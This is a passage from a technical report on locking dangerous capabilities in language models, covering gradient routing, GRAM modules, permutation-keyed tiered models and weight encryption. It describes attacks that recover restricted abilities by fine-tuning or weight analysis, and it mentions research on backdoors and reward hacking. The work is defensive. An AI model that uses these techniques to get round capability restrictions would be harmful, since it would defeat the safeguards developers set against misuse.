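### How gradient routing works

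After each batch, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would lower the loss fastest. Ordinary training then changes every parameter. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying gradients by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form, the update is

new value = old value − η × mask × gradient,

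where η is a small number called the learning rate. A mask of 1 lets a parameter learn from the batch, and a mask of 0 freezes it. For a virology paper, the developer might use 1 for the reserved parameters and 0 for all the others. The whole model still runs on the paper, so the reserved parameters can build on what the rest of the model knows about English and biology.

Cloud and colleagues tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. They added neurons to some layers, routed words from the forest stories to them, and deleted them after training. A little more training on other stories repaired the damage from the deletion. When the team labelled only some of the forest stories, routing removed more of the ability than filtering out the labelled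 stories did, even after they retrained the models on 64 forest stories. With half of the forest stories labelled, loss on forest stories rose by about 0.5 with routing and 0.3 with filtering, according to *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum post that argues for the method. With all of them labelled, filtering held up best against retraining. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

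A test on a model of 0.7 billion parameters had more serious side effects. The team routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 nats on biology papers and 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the initial damage was not limited to biology. After brief fine-tuning on web text and retraining on two biology papers, the remaining increase was 0.18 on biology papers and 0.03 on web text, which shows a small amount of selective removal.

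### Absorption of unlabelled text

Developers rarely know the subject of every document. Cloud and colleagues found that routing also affects related text they had not labelled, an effect they call absorption. Their explanation is that routing some virology papers to the reserved parameters creates features there that help with virology in general. When the model later trains on an unlabelled virology paper, those features already predict part of it, so the error is smaller and the other parameters have less to learn.

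A toy example shows why this could matter. Suppose predicting a virology term requires a total strength of 1, which can come from a general weight *c*, a reserved weight *m*, or both. Both start at 0, and each update is proportional to the remaining error, 1 − *c* − *m*. A labelled batch changes only *m*, while an unlabelled batch changes *c* and *m* equally. If half the virology batches have labels, *m* grows twice as fast as *c*, and learning stops when *m* is about 2/3 and *c* is about 1/3. Deleting *m* then leaves a third of the original strength. If the developer instead filters out the labelled half and trains an ordinary model on the rest, *c* eventually reaches 1.

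Absorption can extend beyond the kind of text the developer labelled. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one entry of the internal vector in a 303-million-parameter model, that entry also became associated with words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento". In the virology test, the loss on biology papers was still 0.17 higher when the team left out the 20 routed words.

The reserved parameters can absorb unlabelled text only if they are active when the model trains on it. DEMix, the older design with one expert per domain, runs a single expert at a time. In the forest test, it sent unlabelled forest stories to the general expert, which learned them. Deleting the forest expert then removed nothing unless every forest story had a label.

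### Selective Gradient Masking

The 2024 method blocks the error signal as it travels back through certain layers. This distorts the updates to earlier parameters, and some weights outside the reserved group still learn from the restricted text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead compute the full gradient and then discard the parts that belong to frozen parameters. They call this Selective Gradient Masking. To remove biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, they took these steps:

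1. In every block of the model, reserve 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology.
2. Sort the articles into biology, a small group of confirmed non-biology, and everything else. Here, 10% of the non-biology articles went into the confirmed group and 90% into the last group.
3. On biology articles, run the whole model but update only the reserved parameters.
4. On confirmed non-biology articles, set the reserved parameters to zero and update the rest. This prepares the model to work without them.
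5. On everything else, run and update the whole model as in ordinary training.
6. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero permanently.

The large unsorted group allows for labelling errors. If a medical article contains some biology, the reserved parameters are running and can absorb it.

#### Missing labels

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They hid some of the Spanish labels, then tried to remove the model's Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model read 144 million Spanish tokens without any masking. After ablation, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives the leakage, about 0.007. For filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because an ordinary model learns normally from whatever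 the filter misses.

Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models. With 1% unlabelled, the routed model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained on perfectly filtered text. But it was worse at English than the filtered model, performing about as well as that model had after 80% of its training.

The team also looked for absorption directly. They ran a trained model without masks and measured how strongly each kind of text would change each group of parameters. Spanish text would mainly change the reserved parameters. But its updates to the general parameters were only slightly weaker than those from English, so update size can't fully explain the low leakage.

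#### Damage to neighbouring subjects

On Wikipedia, the team compared routing with a weak filter, which removed only biology, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They converted each loss into the share of the ordinary model's training computation that a developer could save and still get the same result. A higher number means worse performance:

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | Culture, geography and history |
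|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models improved on general subjects because they were trained on more general articles in place of the ones removed. Routing removed the most biology knowledge, but it damaged neighbouring subjects far more than the weak filter did. Absorption is a likely cause, since the reserved parameters may also take in the biology that medical articles depend on. For a developer who cares about medicine, the weak filter looks better in this test. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that these results might make filtering look practical, but argue that a frontier model could learn a dangerous subject from the few documents a filter misses.

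#### Relearning biology

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model. The model that had undergone RMU unlearning needed 50 steps and about 13 million tokens of biology. The model trained with the weak filter needed 325 steps. The model trained with the strict filter and the routed model each needed 350 steps, or about 92 million tokens of biology, which is about two thirds of the biology text in the whole dataset.

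The routed model could have resisted relearning biology partly because it was slightly worse in general. To check, the team compared it with filtered models from earlier in training, when their general loss was no better than the routed model's. In this comparison, the routed model relearned biology about as slowly as the weakly filtered one. Its first gains were faster, which suggests that ablation removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

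#### The model for approved users

Access control also requires a model that is good at biology for the people allowed to use it for that. Before ablation, the routed Wikipedia model's loss on biology was only as good as an ordinary model's after 15% of its training computation, so a vetted biologist would have gained little from it. Shilov and colleagues improved it by reserving 256 hidden units instead of 64 and letting biology articles update some shared weights. The loss before ablation then matched an ordinary model's after 70% of its training computation, and the loss after ablation matched an ordinary model's after 12%. Ablation removed biology less completely than it had before these changes, but the two versions now differed enough to be useful.

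### The GRAM algorithm

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, to produce many capability profiles from one model. Each block of an ordinary model has a feedforward layer. GRAM keeps this layer as the core and adds a smaller module beside it for every restricted field. If *h* is the vector that enters the layer, the output is

*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*h*) + …

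*E*₁ is the core, which always runs. Each other *E* is a module, and its *m* is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. If the core outputs (2, 0) and the virology module outputs (0.5, 1), the next part of the model receives (2.5, 1) with virology on and (2, 0) with it off. GRAM chooses modules by the label on the text during training and by the user's profile afterwards, instead of using a learned router as a mixture of experts does.

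Roland and colleagues count all the shared parameters as part of the core, including attention and the vocabulary. Three settings control how the core and the modules mix:

- The auxiliary factor is how often training draws on a restricted field, relative to its natural share of the text.
- The auxiliary spread is the probability that the core also learns from a restricted batch.
- Core robustness is the probability that a randomly chosen module runs and learns during a general batch.

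Training then repeats the following procedure:

1. Choose a general batch or a restricted one, using the auxiliary factors.
2. For a restricted batch, run the core and that field's module. Always update the module, and update the core with a probability equal to the auxiliary spread.
3. For a general batch, run and update the core. With a probability equal to core robustness, also run and update one random module.

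When the model is in use, the provider keeps the core and the modules in the user's profile and ablates the rest.

#### One virology batch and one general batch

In the main experiment, the auxiliary spread was 0.5, core robustness was 0.2, and the auxiliary factor for virology was 3. When a batch consists of papers about herpes viruses, the text passes through the core's 6,400 hidden units and the virology module's 640 in each of the model's 24 blocks, and the layer adds their outputs. The modules for cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp are off. The training algorithm then computes the loss and updates the virology module. There is a 50% chance that it also updates the core.

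Some batches contain general text, such as web pages about gardening. On four out of five of these, only the core runs and learns. On the rest, one of the four modules also runs and learns. Each module therefore trains on about 5% of general batches, which teaches it not to disrupt the model on ordinary text.

The core learns from plenty of virology text under the actual settings, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simpler account in which only the virology module does. The dataset contained about 40 million tokens of virology. Training drew on it three times as often and updated the core half the time, so the core learned from about 60 million tokens, counting repeats. Keeping virology away from the core therefore can't fully explain the removal, which must also depend on the module learning faster and leaving the core less to learn.

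#### Choosing the settings

Roland and colleagues varied the auxiliary spread on children's stories. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the compute ratio, which expresses a loss as the share of the baseline's training needed to reach it, from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 on a permitted topic. But the ratio on forgotten topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89 before fine-tuning and from 0.78 to 0.97 after it, so at the highest setting a little fine-tuning recovered almost all of the forgotten capability.

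Core robustness has to be moderate. With it set to 0, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with every module off but only 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never seen general text. At 1, the core came to depend on a module being on, and the score with all modules off fell to 0.79. Settings between 0.4 and 0.8 gave about 0.93 both with all modules off and with one on.

If the auxiliary spread and core robustness were both 0, no restricted text could influence the core. A user without the virology module would then have the same guarantee as a user without a virology adapter on a filtered base model. The main experiments used higher values to get better performance, so only testing can establish how much virology knowledge remains in the core.

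### Results on children's stories

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on two million short stories covering 48 topics. They made modules for four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, and treated the other 44 as general text. They then had the model continue a story about a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his home. The boy met a small alien when the alien module was on. The story was still coherent with the module off, but the boy found tiny robots working in the fields instead.

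The table gives average compute ratios for models with 26 million parameters. A good method scores high in the first two columns and low in the last two.

| Method | General stories | Permitted topic | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
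| Separately fine-tuned copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM came very close to filtering in every column. LoRA scored lower on forgotten topics, but it may not have removed more, since it was also worse at general stories. DEMix is the extreme case, forgetting the most because it had learned so little. Each expert had to learn English from its own share of the stories.

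The team also increased the number of modules from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of restricted text the same. Scores stayed around 0.9 on permitted topics and around 0.88 on general stories. Scores on forgotten topics ranged from 0.65 to 0.74, rising slightly with more modules.

### Four restricted fields in one model

The main experiment used models of 800 million parameters and text closer to what a developer would use. The general text was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and scientific papers. The restricted text covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, each with about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. The general papers went through the same conversion as the restricted ones, so that a model couldn't score well on virology just by learning how papers look.

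With at most one field switched on, the GRAM model closely matched five separately filtered models on general text, permitted fields and forgotten fields. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well as they did. Its compute ratio on virology was about 0.98 with the module on.

MaxEnt initially scored low on the forgotten fields, as intended, but fine-tuning brought its score most of the way back to the baseline. The team had searched for the best learning rate and retain weight for each profile, so careless tuning does not explain the recovery.

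GRAM used the same training computation as one ordinary model, while filtering used five times as much. Each GRAM training step takes extra computation, so the team shortened its training to keep the comparison fair. Each module adds 10% to the size of the feedforward layers, so storing all four adds 40%, but someone with one permitted field runs only 10% more.

A provider can also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. Raising this number steadily improved performance in the restricted field and left performance on general text unchanged. A provider could use this to give partial access, but the experiments measured only loss, so they don't show which tasks a half-strength virology module could do.

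#### LoRA does as well when every label is present

Separately trained adapters also matched filtering. Roland and colleagues trained a base model on general text alone, froze it, and then trained a LoRA adapter for each field. With complete labels and one field at a time, this worked about as well as GRAM with the same training compute. In another test, on 100-million-parameter models, they built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and the separately trained adapters as small feedforward modules. The type of module made little difference to the results.

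This setting suited LoRA, as the team points out. Each field had little text, and the adapters were trained on it only briefly, so their limited capacity was less of a problem. But this evidence gives a provider with accurate labels and a few small fields little reason to choose GRAM over the simpler LoRA, unless users need several fields at once.

### Combining modules

GRAM did better than LoRA when several fields were enabled at once. It scored the same on virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone. Adding four LoRA adapters together lowered performance in every field, much as mixing adapters did in the hospital and company systems. GRAM had never trained with more than one module on, and Roland and colleagues do not know why its modules combine so well.

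If this holds for every combination, one training run could produce every profile, while filtering would need a separate run for each. The published comparison covers only one module against all four, so a provider would still have to test the combinations it planned to offer.

### Training with half the labels missing

The other difference appeared when the team removed the labels from half the training text. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general, so their shared parameters learned from unlabelled virology papers as from any other text. GRAM ran and updated the core and all four modules on every unlabelled batch, so the matching module could still absorb specialised material.

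With every module or adapter off, GRAM had an average compute ratio of 0.60 on the forgotten fields, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. It scored slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. These models had 400 million parameters. Each result was the average of three training runs, with a margin of error of about 0.01, so the gap on the forgotten fields is much too large to be chance.

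To get this result, the team had to shrink the core to 95% of its usual size and each module to 1.25%, compared with 10% in the main experiment. They tested only the fully restricted model, so it is unclear how well such small modules would work for a vetted virologist. The Wikipedia experiments showed that strong forgetting can make the model worse for users who are allowed the capability.

The missing labels were also easier to handle than real classifier errors, because the team knew which batches had no label and could switch on all the modules for them. If a classifier confidently marks a virology paper as general, GRAM treats it as a general batch and usually leaves the virology module off, so the core has to learn the paper. Real classifiers also tend to miss unusual documents rather than a random half, and Roland and colleagues list such uneven errors as an open question. The Wikipedia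 experiment with Selective Gradient Masking is more realistic in this respect, because it used a real classifier and left most articles unsorted.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, up to 5 billion parameters, and trained larger models on more text. At every size, GRAM and LoRA performed close to a model trained on data filtered to keep only general text and virology. As models grew, the compute ratio on forgotten fields fell for all three methods, both before and after fine-tuning.

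This is encouraging, but as the team points out, the larger models were still better at the forgotten capabilities in absolute terms, which is what matters to an attacker. The ratio can fall even as absolute ability rises because it compares each model with a baseline of the same size, and larger baselines learn more.

The growing resistance to fine-tuning has a similar problem. The team fine-tuned every model on about half a million tokens per field, which was about 22% of the text in each field for the smallest model but only 0.2% for the largest. The same amount of text would probably recover a smaller share of what the larger baseline had learned, even if the larger model were no harder to attack in absolute terms.

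There was only one training run at each of the two largest sizes, and GRAM's score for permitted virology at 5 billion parameters did not fit the pattern of the other results. The team attributes this to a change in how it grouped text. Training usually splits a large batch into pieces and adds up their gradients before updating the parameters. Below 5 billion parameters, all the pieces in a GRAM batch came from the same kind of text, which weakened the modules' learning, so the team compensated by sampling restricted text three or four times as often. At 5 billion, the team combined pieces from different kinds of text, which solved the problem, but forgot to reduce the extra sampling.

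In a single comparison at 200 million parameters, mixing the pieces raised GRAM's score on permitted fields from 0.75 to 1.11 and left its score on forgotten fields almost unchanged. That gain is larger than most of the differences between methods in the main experiment. The scaling results are therefore better evidence that the modules can be removed than of how much an approved user would lose or gain as models grow.

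### What the experiments leave untested

Half a million tokens is a small fine-tuning budget, and repeated passes over the same text add no new information. Selective Gradient Masking has faced a harder test, with 92 million tokens of biology, and O'Brien and colleagues attacked filtered models with about 300 million. Nobody has shown that GRAM still matches filtering against an attack of that size. The tests also assume that the attacker doesn't have the restricted module, but someone who stole the complete file would have it.

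Roland and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, not whether they could answer a virology question or find a software flaw. Shilov and colleagues chose this measure because their models were too small to do meaningfully well on tests of dangerous knowledge. Prediction error, or loss, usually tracks ability, but an average over millions of words can hide how well a model knows the few facts that matter most. Shilov and colleagues partly addressed this by checking individual tokens in biology articles, and found that their model got worse at predicting many of them, not just a few extreme cases.

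After pretraining, developers train models further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would preserve the separation. If a developer updated the whole model on instruction data that included detailed answers about viruses, the core could learn some virology. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, have since used routing during post-training to remove reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating) in models of up to 32 billion parameters. They added new modules at that stage, so their work doesn't show whether a separation created in pretraining would last through post-training.

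The hardest problem is that a restricted subject is entangled with others. Roland and colleagues labelled text by the collection it came from, so an educational web page about viruses counted as general text. Switching off the virology module therefore removed only the knowledge that the research papers had added. A developer could label those web pages as virology too, but would then have to decide how to label immunology and cell biology. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing may offer a better trade-off than filtering in such cases because it can target a narrower part of the subject, but they do not claim that it avoids the trade-off.

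### Routing compared with filtering

*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* bases its claim on imperfect labels, flexible access and monitoring. The argument about labels has the best support, since routing removed more of the targeted capability than filtering did in the tests with forest stories, Spanish, Wikipedia biology and the four restricted fields. Accurate labels are hard to get. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of those it flagged were relevant. Using it as a filter would have removed more than 8% of the training data.

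Routing loses its advantage over filtering when the labels are good. In the Spanish experiments, when the classifier caught every Spanish story, models trained with routing forgot no more than models trained with filtering, and they usually did worse in English. The argument in the forum post also depends on the reserved parameters having enough room. If they don't, the rest of the model has to store what doesn't fit.

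Flexible access is an advantage over filtering, but not over LoRA unless users need combinations of fields. For monitoring, the post suggests gradually weakening a module to see how the model's behaviour changes, which GRAM's adjustable modules make possible. But a GRAM module runs on every request from a user who has access to it, so knowing that the virology module is on does not reveal whether a particular answer used virology.

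One reader of the post thought that frontier developers would choose filtering because routing lowers performance. In the Wikipedia test, the drop in performance on general subjects was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training computation. This would be a lot of computation to give up for a single restricted model, but much less than a second training run would need. Another reader suspected that earlier layers would learn the restricted material through the reserved weights. Selective Gradient Masking prevents this for labelled text by freezing every other parameter. The low leakage in the Spanish tests suggests that unlabelled text teaches those layers only a little of the material, at least in small models.

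Filtering the training data is therefore probably the better choice for a developer who wants the same restriction for everyone and can label the text accurately. Routing makes more sense for a provider with many profiles or unreliable labels, if the results hold in much larger models.

No developer has reported using GRAM in a product. Roland and colleagues, who work mainly at the company AE Studio, developed it with Anthropic. When they published it in July 2026, they called the research preliminary and said that Anthropic had not applied it to any production model. Anthropic confirmed this and said it was not sure it ever would. To adopt GRAM, a developer would have to change how it labels its data and runs its most expensive training, and Roland and colleagues expect that some developers may prefer to avoid the added complexity.

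## Secret keys that rearrange the weights of an open model

A developer who releases a model with removable modules has to delete the restricted ones first, and approved users then need to get them separately. Tiered Language Models, a design El Feghali and colleagues published in June 2026, is meant to give everyone the same complete file while reserving some of the model's abilities for people with a secret key. The team wants outside scientists to be able to study the model, and organisations with sensitive data to run it on their own machines. Access control is hardest when the weights are released, because anyone can inspect and change them and no provider checks accounts.

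The key is a list of parameter swaps. Without it, the file runs as an ordinary public model. A key holder makes the swaps, which move some parameters to new positions without changing their values and produce a second model with additional abilities.

### How a swap changes the model

In the main experiments, the key covered about 5% of the parameters. Each swap exchanges two attention heads or two feedforward neurons, always from different layers. A neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights when it moves.

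For example, suppose a single number passes through two layers with two neurons each. Every neuron multiplies the number by its own weight, and the layer adds the results to the number. (Real neurons work on long vectors and also apply a nonlinear function.) The key lists one swap, between neurons B and C:

| Arrangement | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Result for an input of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | A = 1, B = 2 | C = −1, D = 3 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, then 4 − 4 + 12 = 12 |
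| Keyed | A = 1, C = −1 | B = 2, D = 3 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, then 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

The four weights are the same, but the output is 6 instead of 12. Swapping A and B would have no effect, because a layer can add up its neurons' results in any order. Swapping B and C a second time restores the public model.

A developer can't add a key to a finished model, because its layers depend on every part being in the right place. Random swaps covering 5% of Qwen-3-8B's weights lowered its score on the MMLU exam from 74.7% to 50.8%. The developer therefore has to train both arrangements of the weights, the original and the keyed one, from the beginning.

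### Training both arrangements

In the first stage, both arrangements learn from the same general text. The parameters that the key moves get different updates from the rest:

gradient for the movable parameters = ∇*L*(keyed),

gradient for the rest = 0.5∇*L*(public) + 0.5∇*L*(keyed),

where *L* is the usual loss for predicting text. The public arrangement has no influence over the movable parameters, so it learns to rely mainly on the others. This makes it less sensitive to changes in the movable parameters later.

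In the second stage, the developer freezes the rest of the model and trains only the movable parameters, in the keyed arrangement, on private data. The main part of the loss is

*L*(keyed, private data) + β × KL(public before, public now).

The KL term measures how far the public model's predictions on general text have drifted since the first stage. Suppose the public model used to give two next words a probability of 50% each and now gives them 60% and 40%. The KL term is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02 nats. The team multiplied this term by a β of 0.1, so it adds 0.002 to the loss. A smaller β let the keyed model learn the private data better, but the public model drifted more.

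### Spanish, instructions and biographies

El Feghali and colleagues trained models of 180 million and 650 million parameters on English web pages. They then trained the keyed arrangement of the larger model's weights on 4 billion tokens of Spanish. The keyed arrangement improved steadily at Spanish and remained stable at English, while the public arrangement did not improve at Spanish or get worse at English.

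They also trained the keyed arrangement of the 650-million-parameter model to follow instructions. Its win rate, as judged by another model, rose from about 50% to more than 85% within 500 steps, while the public arrangement's fell to about 15%. The two rates add up to about 100%, so the judge may have compared the arrangements with each other. In that case, the public arrangement's win rate would have fallen because the keyed one improved, which is consistent with the public arrangement's loss on English text staying almost flat.

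To test memory for exact facts, the team invented 400 people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary. The smaller model learned to recall these details perfectly in its keyed arrangement but never got one right in its public arrangement.

The last experiment used three keys, each covering a separate 5% of the parameters, to add German, then Turkish, then Spanish to the smaller model. A second penalty kept each new language from harming the model's performance in the earlier ones. The public model's loss on general text varied by less than 0.005 nats throughout. The tiers are nested, so someone with access to Spanish also has German and Turkish. This suits an organisation with levels of clearance, but not a provider that wants to give one customer access to virology and another access to cybersecurity. The team did not test independent keys.

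### The cost of training and the size of a key

Running both arrangements at every step, as the main experiments did, roughly doubles the computation needed for pretraining. In a separate test on the smaller model, the team ran the keyed arrangement only once every 20 steps, which added about 5% to the computation, and the keyed model still learned Spanish almost as well. The public model also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. Together, these increases imply about 11% more total computation for an equally good public model.

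The key is small because it contains only positions. If there are *N* units and the key lists *k* swaps, the number of possible keys is

*N*! / ((*N* − 2*k*)! × 2^*k* × *k*!).

Four neurons and one swap give 24/(2 × 2 × 1) = 6 possible keys, so 2.6 bits are enough to identify the key. The same method gives a key size of 5.85 KiB for the 180-million-parameter model, although the team's actual key files are larger because their format is less compact. A LoRA adapter that learned Spanish about as well took up 3 MiB. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the team calculates 266 KiB for a key and 1.9 GiB for an adapter.

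Publishing a filtered base model and withholding the adapter is safer than publishing a tiered model, because the public file then contains nothing learned from the restricted data. A tiered model's public file contains the restricted knowledge, protected only by the difficulty of finding the right arrangement of the weights. El Feghali and colleagues object that withholding adapters prevents outside researchers from studying the private abilities, but researchers without the key can't run those abilities in a tiered model either.

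### Attacks on the released weights

The team tried three attacks on the model that had memorised the biographies. In the first, the attacker knew part of the key. Accuracy stayed near zero until more than 90% of the swaps were correct, then rose steeply, so a partial leak of the key would probably reveal few exact facts. A general skill might return more gradually, since a model can get somewhat better at Spanish without getting precise details right, but the team did not run this test on Spanish.

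In the second attack, the attacker looked for movable units by the size of their weights, because private training tends to leave movable neurons with smaller weights than the others. An attacker who knew how many units the key covered and how it grouped the weights could identify them with an F1 of about 54%. The attacker picked exactly as many units as the key covered, so about 54% of the picks were right. On the three-language model, the best F1 was about 41%.

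An attacker who knows the units must still pair them correctly, and even 20 units can be paired in 654,729,075 ways. But a large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a search hard. A shuffled deck of cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, yet anyone can sort it because each card shows where it belongs. The differences in size show that the weights contain some clues to the key, and El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack could combine these clues with others.

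In the third attack, the attacker had half the biographies and fine-tuned all the parameters of the public arrangement on them. The model learned that half perfectly but got none of the other half right, even after 100 passes over the data. It did no better than two models that had never seen any biographies. Password-locked models were much less resistant to fine-tuning, since a few examples often unlocked them.

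No two people share a profession, hobby or salary, so learning half of the facts doesn't help with the rest, as in Deeb and Roger's tests of unlearning. The score of zero is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning the public arrangement doesn't switch it to the keyed one. But the model learned these biographies in a short fine-tuning run, and Deeb and Roger often found such facts harder to recover than facts from pretraining, so the result may not hold for knowledge learned from billions of tokens.

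We can conclude even less from it about a general skill such as Spanish. Fine-tuning the public model on Spanish will teach it Spanish whether or not its weights already contain some knowledge of it, so the question is whether the model learns faster than it would have before the private training. It might, because the neurons trained on Spanish still run in their public positions, but nobody has tested this. Even a perfect key could only make the public model as hard to retrain as one that had never learned the skill.

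### Leaked keys

As with SudoLM, everyone with access to a tier uses the same key, so one careless holder can unlock the tier for everyone. Developers cannot recall released weights, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, so a leaked key will keep working on every existing copy. A new key would protect only a new release, and the developer would have to repeat the pretraining to produce that release.

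With several tiers, the damage from a leak depends on whose keys leak. The first key alone exposes only the first tier, but someone with top-level access holds all the keys and can expose every tier. The keys are also small, so they are easy to pass on.

McGill-NLP has deliberately released the key for at least one of its models, *TLM-70M*, in the same public folder as the weights. The model belongs to a series ranging from 20 million to 650 million parameters. A public key offers no protection, but it lets other researchers compare the two arrangements of the weights and look for better attacks.

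### TrojanNet and the missing proof

El Feghali and colleagues warn readers not to treat the partial-key results as a guarantee. They have no cryptographic proof, which would show that recovering the restricted ability without the key is at least as hard as a problem experts believe nobody can solve in a reasonable time.

The closest forerunner of their method does come with a proof, though a limited one. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, imagined an industrial spy who smuggles a secret model out of a company inside an innocent-looking one. Their method, TrojanNet, shuffles the individual weights within each layer. Training minimises

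*L*(public task, weights) + *L*(secret task, shuffled weights).

One image classifier trained this way scored 94.33% on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of ten kinds of object, and 75.15% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds, while separate networks scored 94.45% and 75.14%. A single network could hold four tasks with little loss of accuracy. The key only has to seed a random number generator that produces the shuffle, so a few hundred bits are enough. The same method should work for tiered models, whose swaps are also random.

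Guo and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any shuffle would make a given network good at a given task, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. But a particular trained network may be an easy case, and cryptography requires problems that are hard for nearly every randomly chosen key. The proof also concerns shuffles of individual weights, while tiered models swap whole neurons and attention heads.

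*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies hidden rules that make a model behave differently on certain inputs. It shows that such a rule can't have cryptographic strength if it affects training only through the labels on the examples. Anyone who has as many labelled examples and knows the training procedure can repeat the training and recover the rule about as accurately as the model learned it. This result doesn't apply to tiered models, because their key also determines where the weights go and which updates they receive. Whether their keys are secure remains an open question.

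Developers can also build cryptography into the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) puts the public key of a digital signature scheme into a network. The network can then check a signature, but nobody can learn to forge one by reading its weights. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) builds a transformer whose hidden behaviour others can't trigger, even with full access to the weights. A signature check alone would not protect a capability such as virology if the knowledge were stored in readable weights, because an attacker could remove the check.

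### Encrypting the weights

Several other designs lock a whole model instead of one ability. In *LLA* (2025), the key controls how the feedforward layers shuffle their intermediate values, and the hardware that runs the model stores the key. *LoREnc* (2026) removes a low-rank part of the weights and gives authorised users what they need to compensate for the missing part. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) confines later training to the key, so that an update doesn't weaken the lock. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied locks of this general kind in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. They found that methods for disguising weights on users' devices are largely heuristic and that several published ones share a weakness.

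Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SECNEURON*, use standard encryption to lock separate tasks in a finished model. They first measure how active each neuron is on each task, then calculate

score = (activity on this task) − λ × (highest activity on any other task).

With λ set to 1, a neuron with an activity of 0.9 on code and a highest activity of 0.3 on any other task scores 0.6 for code. The developer encrypts the model once, using different keys for different groups of neurons. Everyone downloads the same file, receives keys for their permitted tasks, and runs the model without the neurons they can't decrypt. If two tasks share neurons, users permitted to do either task can decrypt them. To add a permission, the developer sends 694 bytes instead of another 6.4 GB model.

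The restrictions vary in strength. On a 6.7-billion-parameter model, locking code and email lowered the model's accuracy at predicting code tokens from 71.7% to 25.0%. Its accuracy on mathematics, which remained available, fell from 65.8% to 62.1%. On a 27-billion-parameter model, locking health and code lowered accuracy on code only from 82.0% to 50.8%.

Wang and colleagues prove that their encryption is secure if the standard ciphers it uses are secure. They also prove that users who pool their keys can't unlock a task that none of them is allowed to use, provided that each task depends on enough neurons of its own. Two users with permission for different tasks can still share access to both, and a group whose members together have every permission can rebuild the full model. The developer can't take back neurons that a user has already decrypted and copied.

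According to the team, a user would have to try 2¹²⁸ possible keys to recover a locked task. But the user may not need the original neurons, because they could fine-tune the neurons that are already readable to do the missing task. The published experiments did not test how much training that would take.

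## Making a restriction survive fine-tuning

Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune them, and customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can change them through the provider. To make a restriction survive, a developer can train the model to resist fine-tuning or avoid teaching it the restricted capability.

### Why a few steps can be enough

A model learns a subject from millions or billions of tokens, but a restriction added afterwards may change only how the model uses that knowledge. Suppose a model has learned 1,000 facts and states fact *i* with strength *g* × *k*ᵢ. All the facts share *g*, each has its own *k*, and *g* and every *k* start at 1. A superficial restriction sets *g* to 0. Fine-tuning the model on ten of the facts then raises *g*, and all 1,000 return. In a model that never learned the facts, *g* is 1 and every *k* is 0. The same fine-tuning raises only ten of the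 *k*s, so the other 990 facts stay unknown.

Real models are less tidy, but many unlearned and password-locked models have behaved like the first case.

### Training against a simulated attacker

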